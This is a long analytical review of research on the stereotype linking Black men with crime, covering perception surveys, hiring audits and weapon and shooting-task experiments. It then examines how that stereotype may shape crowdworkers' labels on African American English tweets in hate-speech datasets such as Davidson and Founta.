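A belief about a group's average crime rate is different from a judgement about an individual. People who object that Black men are linked with crime because they commit more of it confuse the two.

Suppose, for illustration, that three in every 100 men in one group commit a violent crime in a given year, compared with one in every 100 in another group. Someone who believes these figures is right about the averages. Someone who thinks the first figure is nine in 100 is right that the first group's rate is higher, but exaggerates it. Someone who knows the true figures but treats every man in the first group as a violent criminal is wrong about 97 of every 100, so knowing the average doesn't make that judgement reasonable.

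News coverage could produce the exaggerated version even if every story were true. The chance that a Black person is arrested can be written as

*P*(arrested | Black) = *P*(Black | arrested) × *P*(arrested) / *P*(Black)

A viewer in 1996 who took the Black share of suspects from television (37%) instead of arrest records (21%) would overestimate the chance that a Black person was a suspect by a factor of about 1.8, even if the rest of the calculation were right. The same viewer would underestimate the chance for a white person by a quarter. Together, these errors would inflate the ratio of Black to white risk by a factor of about 2.3.

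Quillian and Pager accept that the stereotype has some basis. Black neighbourhoods did have more crime on average, though the association tends to disappear once researchers account for economic conditions. They argue that residents exaggerated this association. Whether their study shows this depends mainly on how well its controls measured crime.

If recorded crime is only a rough measure of real crime, some of the real difference between neighbourhoods is counted in *c* instead of *b*. Residents who perceived crime perfectly would then appear to be stereotyping. This is a serious possibility because police records miss many crimes, and the victim reports in Chicago came from an average of only 26 people per census area. In Baltimore, recorded crime didn't significantly predict perceived crime in the full model, so controlling for it can't have removed much.

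Quillian and Pager concede that they can't rule out that a condition they didn't measure affected their estimate. They also give two reasons to think the estimate is too low. White people who most strongly associate Black neighbours with crime tend to move away and drop out of the sample. Complaints about noise and insults may also reflect the stereotype, so controlling for them may hide part of its effect.

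*In the eye of the beholder* reports an experiment that avoids the problem of unmeasured conditions. Researchers showed people identical neighbourhoods and randomly varied whether the residents they saw were white, Black or a mixture. Participants rated five things, including safety, property upkeep and schools. White participants who saw white residents gave better ratings on four of the five than those who saw Black residents. Those who endorsed negative stereotypes were the most likely to give the Black neighbourhoods low ratings.

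The difference must have come from the residents' race, because nothing else had changed. But the experiment can't show that participants exaggerated, because someone who knows nothing about a street except what is on the screen might be using race to guess at an average, and the guess could be roughly right. The surveys do compare perceptions with a measure of actual crime, but they can't establish that race caused the gap between the two.

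In *Race and Biases in Perceptions of the Risk of Criminal Victimization* (2007), Quillian and Pager tested exaggeration more directly by comparing people's estimates of their risk of becoming victims with actual victimisation. *Strangers, Neighbors, and Race* reports that their work, published in 2010, found that people tend to overestimate this risk in places with more minority residents, particularly African Americans. The comparison doesn't depend on police records, so it answers part of the objection to the earlier study.

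The studies support the view that the stereotype exaggerates a real difference in averages, though they don't establish by how much. This dispute matters a great deal for arrest records, because the label is supposed to represent offending itself. It matters less for labelled tweets, because annotators can read what each tweet says, and even a perfectly accurate figure for offending gives them no reason to call a harmless one hateful.

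### Criminal records and job applicants

Pager also tested how people treat a Black man when they have better information about him than a stereotype. In a 2001 study published in 2003, she sent two Black and two white young men to apply for entry-level jobs with 350 employers in Milwaukee. The men worked in same-race pairs with equivalent invented CVs. One man in each pair said he had served 18 months in prison for a drug felony, and the partners took turns in this role.

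Employers called back 34% of white applicants without a criminal record and 17% of those with one. For Black applicants, the figures were 14% and 5%. A white man who admitted to a felony therefore did at least as well as a Black man with a clean record. A record also cut Black applicants' chances of a callback by nearly two-thirds, compared with half for white applicants.

The comparison between men with and without a record is very well controlled, because both members of a pair applied to the same employer. The comparison between races is slightly less so, because the Black pair and the white pair visited different employers. Still, the 20-point difference between Black and white applicants without records is hard to attribute to chance.

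Employers may have suspected the Black applicants of crime whatever the form said. If so, the institutional and individual layers of criminalisation produced similar penalties, one through an actual conviction and the other through skin colour. But an employer who thought Black men lazy, or who just preferred white staff, would have made the same decisions. The audit measures discrimination of every kind, and the criminal stereotype may account for only some of it. Laboratory experiments on perceived threat can isolate the stereotype's effect better, because the researcher controls what participants see and judge.

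## Experiments on race, gender and perceived threat

The employers in Pager's study may have had motives other than the criminal stereotype. To isolate the stereotype, psychologists have run experiments in which participants see a face and an object and have less than a second to respond. The faces vary by race and everything else stays the same on average, so a consistent difference in responses must come from race. Most of these experiments involve guns, so they test whether people associate Black men with danger, which is only part of the stereotype.

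### Telling guns from tools

The psychologist Keith Payne introduced the weapon identification task in 2001. A participant sees a Black or white man's face for 200 milliseconds, then a gun or a tool for another 200. Visual noise then covers the object, and the participant presses one key for "gun" or another for "tool". The face does not predict which object follows. Payne found that people recognised guns faster after a Black face than after a white one. When he allowed them only half a second to answer, they also mistook tools for guns more often after a Black face.

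In *The Weapons Identification Task*, Rivers (2017) repeated both experiments with new photographs and 82 students, fewer than a fifth of them white. Half the students had 500 milliseconds to respond and half had 1,000.

| Mistake | Deadline | After a Black face | After a white face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool taken for a gun | 500 ms | 47% | 39% |
| Gun taken for a tool | 500 ms | 25% | 33% |
| Tool taken for a gun | 1,000 ms | 19% | 15% |
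| Gun taken for a tool | 1,000 ms | 15% | 15% |

With the longer deadline, the race of the face mainly affected how fast students responded. They recognised guns about 22 milliseconds faster after a Black face and tools about 22 milliseconds faster after a white one.

Payne used a simple model to work out what the face changes. With probability *C*, a participant controls the response and answers correctly. Otherwise the participant falls back on an automatic answer, which is "gun" with probability *A*. So

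*P*("gun" when it is a gun) = *C* + (1 − *C*)*A*

*P*("gun" when it is a tool) = (1 − *C*)*A*

Subtracting the second line from the first gives *C*, and *A* follows. For Rivers's students with the short deadline, *C* is 0.28 after a Black face and 0.29 after a white one, while *A* is 0.65 and 0.54 respectively. The faces barely affected how well the students could tell guns from tools, but they did affect which way the students guessed.

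Rivers also pooled the published results and found an average correlation of 0.45 across 33 results on errors and 0.33 across 15 results on speed. He tested whether journals had published only the successes and found no sign of it, though he warns that such tests can't rule out some inflation of the averages. Laukenmann, in a dissertation on the task, likewise calls the effect reliably replicated but says that researchers still dispute the mechanism.

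### Deciding whether to shoot

In 1999, four New York police officers fired 41 shots at Amadou Diallo, an unarmed West African immigrant who had reached into his pocket. For *The Police Officer's Dilemma* (2002), Correll, Park and colleagues built a video game to test whether a suspect's race affects the decision to shoot. Empty scenes of parks, stations and pavements appear one after another until a young man appears in one. He holds either a gun or a harmless object (a drinks can, camera, phone or wallet), and the participant presses "shoot" or "don't shoot". Participants lose 20 points for shooting an unarmed man and 40 for failing to shoot an armed one.

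In the first experiment, 40 students had 850 milliseconds to respond and made few mistakes. They shot armed Black men after 544 milliseconds on average and armed white men after 554. They took 11 milliseconds longer to decide not to shoot an unarmed Black man than an unarmed white one. Correll and colleagues then cut the time to 630 milliseconds, and the bias appeared in errors instead of speed. Participants shot 3.3 of every 20 unarmed Black men and 2.4 of every 20 unarmed white men. They failed to shoot 1.5 of every 20 armed Black men and 2.5 of every 20 armed white men. These figures exclude six confusing pictures, including one of a man with a stripe on his shorts that looked like a gun. With all the pictures included, the difference for unarmed men was not statistically significant.

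The two kinds of error can be combined into a measure of accuracy and a measure of caution. Let *H* be the share of armed men whom a participant shoots and *F* the share of unarmed men shot by mistake. These correspond to *t* and *f* in the earlier formula for labels. If *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, then

accuracy: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

threshold: *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

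Accuracy was practically the same for Black men (2.48) and white men (2.47), but participants needed less apparent threat before they shot a Black man (the threshold was −0.24 for Black men and 0.03 for white men).

An annotator with a lower threshold for one group would catch more of that group's truly hateful posts but also mark more of its harmless ones, so both *t* and *f* would rise. An annotator who couldn't follow the dialect would mainly be less accurate. Expert-checked labels could therefore help to tell the two explanations apart, although an annotator who takes every unfamiliar phrase for an insult would also appear to have a low threshold.

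The game's results are similarly ambiguous. People may demand less evidence before shooting a Black man, or a phone in his hand may look more like a gun to them, and both would produce the same *c*. Pleskac, Cesario and Johnson used response times to separate these explanations in *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot* (2018). They modelled the decision as evidence building up until it reaches a threshold, and found that race affected the build-up.

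In the third experiment by Correll and colleagues, the bias was unrelated to students' own prejudice but varied with how much they thought white Americans in general see Black people as violent. In the fourth, Black and white adults were equally biased. These results fit the idea that knowing the stereotype is enough to produce the bias, whatever a person's race.

News coverage can also change how people play the game. PBS reports that civilians showed strong racial bias after reading newspaper articles about Black criminals and none after reading about white criminals. This supports the link Oliver drew between crime news and snap judgements of Black men, at least over a few minutes.

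### Seeing crime and judging size

The memory experiments on news viewers tested the association in only one direction, from crimes to faces. Eberhardt and colleagues (2004), in *Seeing Black*, tested it in both directions, with students and police officers. They first flashed Black faces, white faces or no faces at white male students, too briefly for the students to notice. The students then watched a blurred picture slowly sharpen and pressed a button when they could tell what it showed. According to the National Academies' *Uncovering Unconscious Racial Bias*, the faces made no difference to how soon students identified staplers or cameras. But Stanford Magazine's *Facing Down Stereotypes* reports that students shown Black faces identified crime-related objects, such as guns and handcuffs, sooner.

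Eberhardt and colleagues then reversed the order, exposing people to crime-related words or images before showing them a Black and a white face side by side. People's attention went to the Black face, and so did police officers' attention. When officers who had been thinking about crime later picked the wrong face from a line-up, they tended to choose one that looked more stereotypically Black than the face they had seen.

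In one of the five studies, getting people to think about basketball also drew their attention to Black men's faces, which makes the attention results harder to interpret. Attention therefore follows any strong association with Black men, flattering or not, so a shift of gaze can't show that anyone feels threatened. The experiment with blurred guns is better evidence of an association with crime, because the faces affected how people recognised crime-related objects but not neutral ones.

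*Racial Bias in Judgments of Physical Size and Formidability* (Wilson, Hugenberg and Rule, 2017) reports seven studies in which people who saw photographs of young men judged the Black men to be taller, heavier, more muscular and more capable of harm than white men of the same actual size. The gap remained when the researchers matched the men for measured upper-body strength. Participants who thought a man more formidable were also more willing to excuse police for using force against him in an imagined arrest. Black participants also overestimated Black men's muscularity, but they didn't consider Black men more dangerous or think that force against them was more justified.

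### Black people or Black men

Almost all of these experiments used only male faces. The 20 models in the shooting game were young men, and so were all 48 in Rivers's photographs. They therefore can't test for intersectional bias, which requires a comparison of four groups:

(Black men − white men) − (Black women − white women)

If race had the same effect whatever the person's gender, this difference would be about zero.

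Plant, Goplen and Kunstman (2011), in *Selective Responses to Threat*, added female targets to a shooting task. The racial bias towards shooting appeared for male targets but not for female ones. This suggests that the stereotype of Black people as dangerous is a stereotype of Black men.

In *Are Black Women and Girls Associated With Danger?*, Thiem, Neel and colleagues (2019) flashed faces that varied in race, age and gender before participants sorted objects or words as dangerous or harmless. Participants associated Black women and girls with danger more than white women and girls, though the racial gap was smaller than for men and boys. They also associated Black males with danger more than Black females, but showed no such gender difference for white faces. Black participants showed the racial bias as well.

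The two papers disagree about whether the bias extends to Black women, but both find it stronger for Black men, so the four-group difference is positive in both. The tasks may explain part of the disagreement. Choosing to shoot a woman is a more drastic response than sorting a word that follows her face, so people may hold back only in the shooting task. Rivers also notes that scores on the weapon and shooting tasks correspond only weakly, so a result on one may not hold for the other. Still, the smaller bias against women fits the history of Philadelphia's "colored Amazons" better than no bias would.

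Cesario (2022), in *What can experimental studies of bias tell us about real-world group disparities?*, points out that psychologists explain gender and racial gaps in shootings inconsistently. Plant and colleagues accepted that men are shot more often than women partly because men commit more violence, but researchers on shooting bias rarely consider behaviour when they explain racial gaps. The same question arises in laboratory experiments, where guessing that a man is more dangerous than a woman reflects a real difference in averages. That difference can't fully explain Thiem's results, however, because the participants applied it only to Black faces.

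Age seems to matter less than gender. Todd, Thiem and Neel (2016) found that the weapon bias was as strong after participants saw the faces of five-year-old Black boys as after they saw those of Black men. *Racial bias in implicit danger associations generalizes to older male targets* extended this finding to older men. The photographs of both races in that experiment came from a Florida database of prison inmates, so the racial difference can't have come from comparing prisoners of one race with free men of the other.

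### Three studies of encounters with police

Kim and colleagues cite none of these experiments directly, but they do cite three works on policing.

Najdowski, Bottoms and Goff (2015), in *Stereotype Threat and Racial Differences in Citizens' Experiences of Police Encounters*, asked people how they feel when they deal with police. Black men worried that officers would take them for criminals because of their race, while Black women and white people did not. In a second study, which asked men to imagine a particular encounter, Black men expected to feel more anxious than white men did and to try harder to control themselves, and so to behave in ways that officers commonly read as suspicious. The stereotype could produce some of the behaviour that seems to confirm it. This is good evidence that Black men know about the stereotype and expect it to affect them, and the difference between men and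 women helps support a claim about gender. But the participants described feelings about encounters in general or an imagined one, and nobody observed what officers did.

*Black and Blue* (Hall, Hall and Perry, 2016) is a review prompted by the police killings of unarmed Black men in 2014. It draws on research about stereotypes and about the kind of people who become police officers to suggest how both might have contributed to the deaths. The review can support the claim that the stereotype is a plausible cause of police violence, but it contains no new test of that claim, and much of what it says about police work does not apply to people who label tweets.

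*Perceived Threat Associated with Police Officers and Black Men Predicts Support for Policing Policy Reform* (Skinner and Haas, 2016) reports three studies of public opinion. People who saw Black men as threatening were less likely to support reforms such as limits on lethal force, while people who saw police officers as threatening were more likely to support them. Skinner and Haas also ran an experiment that led participants to associate Black men with threat, which could reduce support for reform depending on how strongly a participant wanted to avoid prejudice. Of the three works, this one comes closest to annotation because it shows perceived threat affecting a considered answer to a written question. However, participants were judging whether police need more freedom to act, which is very different from seeing hatred in a stranger's joke.

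### Small effects and trained officers

In *Is the Evidence from Racial Bias Shooting Task Studies a Smoking Gun?* (2015), Mekawi and Bresin combined 42 studies of the shooting task and similar ones. Participants were quicker to shoot armed Black men than armed white men, by 0.13 standard deviations, and slower to decide not to shoot unarmed Black men, by 0.11. They also had a lower threshold for shooting Black men, by 0.19, with a confidence interval of 0.01 to 0.37. These effects are small by the usual standards of psychology.

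They look much smaller than Rivers's correlations, but those measure something different, namely how consistently the interaction between face and object stands out from the noise within a task. That consistency can be high even if the gap is only a few milliseconds.

Mekawi and Bresin found no overall racial difference in how often participants shot unarmed men, but in states with permissive gun laws, participants shot unarmed men more often if the men were Black. *Pulling away from the trigger* (2024), a large and more recent experiment, also found that participants were more likely to shoot armed men if they were Black, but found no racial difference for unarmed men. Its participants had answered questions about race beforehand, which may have made them more careful.

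*Police officers' prejudice and distrust towards racialized groups* (2026) used the same task with more than 400 police officers and civilians, but with Arab men in place of Black men. Participants made fewer mistakes with armed Arab men than with armed white men (by 0.23 standard deviations) and responded to them faster (by 0.34 standard deviations). Participants therefore still showed racial bias on this task, though the result is not direct evidence about Black men.

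A small shift in threshold can matter a lot when a category is rare. Suppose an annotator wrongly marks 2% of one group's harmless posts as hateful. If the annotator's threshold for another group were lower by 0.27, as it was for the students under time pressure, the annotator would wrongly mark 3.7% of that group's harmless posts. Nobody has shown that annotators' thresholds shift by that much, and the pooled results suggest that the students' shift may have been unusually large. But the size of the laboratory effects isn't by itself a reason to dismiss them.

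The results for police officers are more mixed. In *Across the Thin Blue Line*, Park and Judd report that officers and members of the public both responded faster when a man fitted the stereotype. The public also had a lower threshold for shooting Black men, but the officers did not. Officers were faster and more accurate overall, and Park and Judd suggest that training changes the final decision without removing the association. In *The World Is Not Black and White*, Sadler, Correll and colleagues also found the same bias in officers' response times. According to PBS, trained officers showed bias when the game paired Black men with guns more often, or when the officers belonged to special units that dealt with minority gang members. So training can weaken the stereotype's effect, but working conditions that keep confirming the stereotype can bring the effect back.

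### Whether the laboratory leaves out too much

Cesario accepts that untrained people reliably show racial bias in the shooting game, but he denies that this explains who gets shot by police, mainly because the game omits nearly everything an officer knows. An officer usually has a report from the dispatcher, has seen the neighbourhood and has spoken to the suspect. When Cesario and his colleagues gave students a dispatcher's message before each picture, the racial bias disappeared. This happened whether the message included the man's race, whether he had a weapon (correctly three times in four), or both. In an experiment by Correll and colleagues, the bias also disappeared when the men appeared in dangerous-looking streets.

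More realistic simulations have produced similar results. Officers in these studies face life-size filmed scenes, talk to the people in them and hold a modified handgun that recoils. Of all the tests for racial bias in such studies, about 5% showed bias against Black people and almost 40% showed bias against white people. The suspect's behaviour and the officer's reason for being there mattered more than race.

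Cesario also objects that the game shows equal numbers of armed Black and white men, whereas police meet the two groups at different rates in violent situations. He suspects that few real shootings result from mistaking a phone for a gun within two-thirds of a second. Replication Index's *Psychological Science and Real World Racism* (2023) makes the general point that pressing a button on a computer isn't the same as pulling a trigger.

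Some psychologists and philosophers replied that this argument would rule out much of experimental science, including medicine. Experimenters leave things out on purpose to isolate a cause. The reply is right that experiments can show whether race can affect a judgement, but it doesn't answer Cesario's question about how much race affects a particular judgement outside the laboratory. The dispatcher experiment suggests that for shootings the effect may be much smaller than psychologists had assumed.

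A better reply is that Cesario sets aside the possibility that officers are biased in whom they stop. A biased stop can lead to a shooting even if the officer then decides fairly whether to shoot. The rates at which police meet each group in violent situations may also partly reflect earlier policing, although this is less of a problem for murder than for minor offences.

His objection has less force for labelled data than for police shootings. A crowdworker labelling tweets usually has no training in the dialect, no idea who the writer is talking to and nothing to lose by being wrong. In those respects the worker is much more like a student at a keyboard than an officer on patrol.

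An annotator can read the words of the tweet, and Cesario stresses that stereotypes have little effect when the information in front of a person is clear. If he is right, the criminal stereotype should hardly affect the label on an obvious racial slur or a weather report. It could have the most effect on ambiguous posts, such as mock threats between friends.

### From faces to text

Most annotators read text and can take as long as they like. In Rivers's experiment, doubling the time allowed cut the racial gap in tools mistaken for guns from about eight percentage points to about three. If that trend continued, an annotator with a whole minute might show no bias. However, extra time helps someone tell a wrench from a gun because the picture shows which it is. Rereading a sarcastic tweet doesn't resolve its meaning in the same way, and the participants who misjudged men's height and strength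 did so in considered estimates.

Correll and colleagues describe two older experiments that are closer to annotation because they concern ambiguous behaviour. Duncan (1976) found that people saw a light push as more violent when a Black person did it. Sagar and Schofield (1980) gave 11- and 12-year-old boys drawings and written accounts of everyday incidents, such as one boy bumping into another in a corridor or borrowing a pencil without asking. The researchers changed only the shading of the figures. Both Black and white boys rated the same act as meaner and more threatening when the boy doing it was Black.

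Judging behaviour to be "mean" is much closer to labelling text "hateful" than deciding whether someone is armed is, and the boys in Sagar and Schofield's study did not have to answer within half a second. This makes it more plausible that an annotator's judgement could change in the same way. But the boys could see the race of the person who did the bumping. Experiments on annotators have to establish whether people infer from the words alone that a writer is a Black man before the rest of this research can explain a label.

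## How tweets in African American English are labelled

Annotators label tweets without seeing the writer's face, and researchers who study the labels have to infer race from dialect and gender from wording. Most of their evidence comes from two datasets, usually called Davidson and Founta.

### Two collections of tweets

For *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) started with Hatebase, an online list of terms that internet users had identified as hate speech. They found 33,458 Twitter users who had used a listed term, gathered 85.4 million of their tweets, and sampled about 25,000 that contained such a term. At least three crowdworkers sorted each tweet as hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, or neither. The researchers told them that a word, however offensive, didn't by itself make a tweet hateful. The majority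 label was "hate speech" for 5% of the tweets and "offensive" for 76%.

Davidson and colleagues wanted the middle category partly because some African Americans use the n-word, in the form ending in "-a", in everyday talk, and because people quote rap lyrics. But their sampling affects any comparison between dialects. They collected tweets containing words listed in Hatebase, some of which have harmless meanings, such as "bird", "charlie" and "yankees", so a tweet about baseball could be included. Many of the tweets in African American English (AAE) instead contain the n-word or "bitch". Maronikolakis and colleagues report that annotators chose "neither" for 52% of the tweets in Standard American English (SAE) and only 3% of those in AAE. The sampling could have produced much of that gap.

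Founta, Djouvas and colleagues describe the other dataset in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior* (2018). They drew 87.5% of the tweets at random, and the rest had strongly negative sentiment and at least one offensive word. Five crowdworkers judged each tweet. Of all the workers, 48% came from Venezuela and about 10% from the United States.

Founta and colleagues began with seven labels, but in trial rounds the workers often disagreed about which kind of bad language a tweet contained. They settled on four labels: "abusive", "hateful", "spam" and "normal". "Abusive" was defined as "any strongly impolite, rude or hurtful language using profanity", including language that merely shows intense emotion. A "hateful" tweet had to express hatred towards a targeted person or group, or be intended to insult a group's members, for example because of their race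 or religion.

If tweets in African American English contain more swearing, a higher rate of "abusive" labels may be accurate. But swearing alone can't justify a higher rate of "hateful" labels, and Kim and colleagues base their claim about criminalisation on the "hateful" labels.

### Five datasets and one word

*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* compares these two collections with three others. It trains a simple classifier on each dataset and runs it on tweets from two groups of users, whose language the Blodgett model rated on average as at least 80% Black-aligned or at least 80% white-aligned. If the annotators had linked AAE with abuse, the classifiers should have learned the link.

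| Dataset and label | Black-aligned | White-aligned | Ratio | Ratio among tweets with the n-word ("-a" form) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| Davidson, offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Founta, hateful | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Founta, abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| Golbeck, harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Waseem and Hovy, sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
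| Waseem, sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 | 1.6 |

The disparity remained in the Waseem dataset even though more expert annotators, feminist and anti-racist activists, had labelled it. In the Waseem and Hovy dataset, the "racism" label, which the table omits, went to white-aligned tweets twice as often as to Black-aligned ones, but to hardly any of either. The Founta classifier also marked Black-aligned tweets as spam 1.9 times as often as white-aligned ones, although spam has nothing to do with hostility.

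The last column shows what remained when the researchers looked only at tweets containing the "-a" form of the n-word. The disparity in hate labels disappeared or slightly reversed. These classifiers treated the word almost identically in both groups, but Black-aligned tweets contained it fifteen times as often (2.25% against 0.15%). For the Founta classifier, which marked over 90% of such tweets as hateful, the word's contribution to the racial gap was roughly

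(2.25% × 0.912) − (0.15% × 0.930) = 1.9 percentage points

out of 5.0. The same calculation for the Davidson classifier gives 1.2 points out of 3.0. One word therefore accounts for about two-fifths of the gap in hate labels in each case.

The rest of the gap must come from other features of the tweets. Among tweets containing "bitch", the Founta classifier marked 7.4% of Black-aligned tweets as hateful and 2.7% of white-aligned ones. The n-word could also account for some of that difference, since a tweet may contain both words.

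The tweets the researchers ran the classifiers on had no labels, so the ratios measure disparities, not how many of the flags were wrong. The classifiers were also poor at recognising hate speech. Only a third of the held-out tweets that the Founta classifier marked as hateful had been labelled hateful by annotators.

### A strong link with "offensive" and a weak one with "hateful"

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) compared the human labels with the estimated probability that each tweet was in AAE. The correlation was 0.42 with "offensive" in the Davidson dataset and 0.35 with "abusive" in the Founta dataset. With the hate labels, it was −0.057 in Davidson and 0.141 in Founta. The hate figures may be weaker partly because rare labels tend to produce smaller correlations, but rarity can't explain why the Davidson figure is negative.

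In the Founta dataset, most of the correlation between AAE and "hateful" depends on the n-word. When Sap and colleagues left out tweets containing its singular or plural "-a" form, that correlation fell from 0.141 to 0.047. The correlation between AAE and "abusive" doesn't depend on the word, and rose slightly, to 0.376, without those tweets.

They also trained classifiers on both datasets and counted false positives, taking the annotators' labels as correct. The Davidson classifier marked 46.3% of the AAE tweets that weren't labelled offensive as "offensive", compared with 9.0% of the equivalent white-aligned tweets. For "hate speech", the false positive rate was lower for AAE (0.8%) than for white-aligned English (3.8%).

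The 46.3% is the classifier's false positive rate for the label "offensive" on AAE tweets, not the share of harmless AAE tweets it flagged. The false positives include hateful tweets that the classifier gave the milder label "offensive". Maronikolakis and colleagues found that annotators labelled only about 7% of the AAE tweets in this dataset as anything other than "offensive", and more than half of those as hate speech. The classifier was also more accurate overall on AAE (94.3%) than on white-aligned English (87.5%), because annotators nearly always labelled AAE tweets "offensive".

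The Founta results are easier to interpret because far more of the tweets are ordinary. The false positive rates for "abusive" were 26.0% for AAE and 4.5% for white-aligned English, and for "hateful" they were 1.7% and 0.8%. The classifier also under-flagged white-aligned tweets, classifying as normal 30.5% of those that annotators had labelled abusive, hateful or spam, compared with 4.2% of such AAE tweets. These errors are in addition to any mistakes the annotators made.

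Sap and colleagues then ran their classifiers on 5.4 million tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey, including 374 African Americans. The Davidson classifier gave African Americans' tweets an average 20.0% probability of being offensive, compared with 13.5% for white people's tweets. When they sorted other tweets by dialect, the figures were 38.7% and 18.5%. This is good evidence that the disparity affects actual Black users, but that studies based on dialect overstate its size for Black users as a whole, because many of their tweets contain little or no AAE.

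Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020), in *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling*, used a program to sort the vocabulary of the Founta tweets into 30 topics. Two topics were especially common in tweets labelled abusive or hateful. One consisted of curse words, including the n-word, and was strongly associated with AAE. Many of its typical tweets were complaints or banter that the researchers didn't consider clearly abusive. The other contained angry outbursts, personal attacks and pornography, and was slightly less common in AAE. Most other topics had little connection with dialect or abuse. The link between AAE and the labels therefore seems to come mainly from casual cursing, though the researchers couldn't examine hateful tweets separately because they combined the "abusive" and "hateful" labels.

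### What "77% more likely" means

Kim and colleagues added gender to the analysis. They removed 8,045 duplicates from the 99,996 tweets in the Founta dataset, which left 91,951. They used the Blodgett model to assign a race to each tweet, and trained other programs on public data to guess whether the language was more typical of men or women, and of Republicans or Democrats. They included party because annotators might react to a writer's politics.

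They then fitted logistic regressions, which predict the odds of a label. (If 20% of tweets receive a label, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25.) Without party, their model for "hateful" was

log odds = *a* + *b* × Black + *c* × male + *d* × (Black × male)

The interaction term captures any intersectional effect. Kim and colleagues report that tweets in AAE were up to 3.7 times as likely to be labelled "abusive", and that those in African American male language were up to 77% more likely to be labelled "hateful". The results were similar when they controlled for political party.

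They say they calculated these figures from the regression estimates, so the figures are probably odds ratios. When a label is common, an odds ratio makes the difference in probability seem larger than it is. For example, if 20% of white-aligned tweets were labelled abusive, multiplying the odds by 3.7 would raise the share to 48%, which is 2.4 times as high.

The 77% figure is probably *d*, converted from log odds. If so, it means that the ratio of men's to women's odds of a "hateful" label was 1.77 times as large in AAE as in white-aligned English, and it doesn't compare Black men with white men or with everyone else. Gender made little difference to the "abusive" label.

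Kim and colleagues call their regression naive and the interaction small, and write that their findings "should not be taken at their face value". They are more confident about the 3.7 than the 77%, because errors in guessing race and gender would have to be much larger to remove it. The regression also doesn't account for particular words. The n-word matters so much to the "hateful" label that a gender difference in its use could produce an interaction, and the regression can't rule this out.

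### Black men's tweets and Black women's tweets

Maronikolakis and colleagues repeated the comparison with a different gender classifier and added two datasets. One of these, HateXplain, combines posts from Twitter and Gab, a platform known for hosting the far right. The table gives the share of each group's posts that annotators labelled hateful, then two measures of the interaction calculated from those shares.

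| Dataset | AAE masculine | AAE feminine | SAE masculine | SAE feminine | Interaction (points) | Ratio of odds ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta | 27.9% | 8.8% | 5.5% | 2.4% | 16.0 | 1.7 |
| Davidson | 6.8% | 5.2% | 3.6% | 2.3% | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| HateXplain | 19.4% | 5.6% | 34.4% | 16.0% | −4.6 | 1.5 |

In the Founta dataset, the gap between AAE and SAE is 22.4 percentage points for masculine tweets and 6.4 for feminine tweets, and the interaction is the difference between these gaps. The odds of being labelled hateful were 4.0 times as high for masculine AAE tweets as for feminine ones, and 2.4 times as high in SAE. Dividing 4.0 by 2.4 gives an interaction of about 1.7, close to the 1.77 reported by Kim and colleagues. This isn't independent confirmation, because the two studies used the same labels and dialect model, but it suggests that the result doesn't depend on one particular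 gender classifier.

The "masculine" and "feminine" groups in AAE contained only 971 and 787 tweets. Even so, a rough 95% interval for the ratio runs from 1.2 to 2.3, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Annotators of the Founta dataset also labelled 53.8% of masculine AAE tweets and 69.4% of feminine ones "abusive", which the researchers call "offensive". In total, they labelled 82% of masculine and 78% of feminine AAE tweets either "abusive" or "hateful", compared with 13% and 14% of SAE tweets. Tweets classed as Black women's were thus flagged nearly as often as those classed as Black men's. The two groups differed mostly in which of the two labels they received, and annotators sometimes confused these labels in Founta and colleagues' trials.

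The other two datasets provide much weaker evidence of a special bias against Black men. In the Davidson dataset, the interaction is close to zero in percentage points, and the ratio is below one. In HateXplain, the racial order reverses, with annotators labelling 34.4% of masculine SAE posts hateful, compared with 19.4% of masculine AAE posts. One would expect this if many of the SAE posts came from white supremacists on Gab. Annotators therefore don't always find AAE more hateful, and the source of the posts can matter more than the dialect.

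The figures need some caution because the published counts don't always add up. For HateXplain, Maronikolakis and colleagues list 1,103 feminine posts in total but 2,376 that are both feminine and SAE. They also list 240 feminine AAE posts, but no whole number of posts out of 240 gives the 5.6% reported as hateful. The three percentages for that group would fit a total of 18 posts, one of them hateful. The Founta percentages for masculine AAE tweets do match the listed count.

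Maronikolakis and colleagues also trained classifiers on the Davidson dataset. The classifier trained on a random sample marked 2.4% of masculine AAE tweets and 2.7% of feminine ones as hateful, so it didn't reproduce the small gender gap in the labels. It marked over 90% of both as offensive. Retraining on equal numbers of tweets from each dialect and gender, without changing their labels, made the results for men and women more alike overall but left the racial gap in place.

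### How errors in guessing gender affect the result

The best program Kim and colleagues tried for predicting gender was right 69% of the time for men and 73% for women. Maronikolakis and colleagues kept only confident guesses, and 78.4% of the tweets they classed as masculine came from men, while 79.5% of those they classed as feminine came from women (a measure known as precision).

Suppose the mistakes have nothing to do with the labels. Let *m* and *w* be the true shares of men's and women's AAE tweets that annotators label hateful, and let *a* and *b* be the precision for men and women. The "masculine" group then has a hateful share of *am* + (1 − *a*)*w*, because some of its tweets are really women's. The "feminine" group has *bw* + (1 − *b*)*m*. Subtracting gives

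observed gap = (*a* + *b* − 1) × (*m* − *w*)

With precision of 78.4% and 79.5%, the observed gap is only 58% of the true one. The 27.9% and 8.8% in Founta would then correspond to true shares of about 35% and 2%. Correcting the SAE figures as well would raise the interaction from 16 points to about 28. Precision was lower in Kim and colleagues' study (68% and 73%), so the same kind of error would have reduced the observed gap to about 41% of the true one. On this assumption, both studies understate the bias against Black men.

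But the assumption may well be wrong, because the gender labels and the hate labels are based on the same words. If the classifier treats cursing as a sign of a male writer and annotators treat it as a sign of hatred, the classifier will put hateful-looking tweets in the "masculine" group whoever wrote them.

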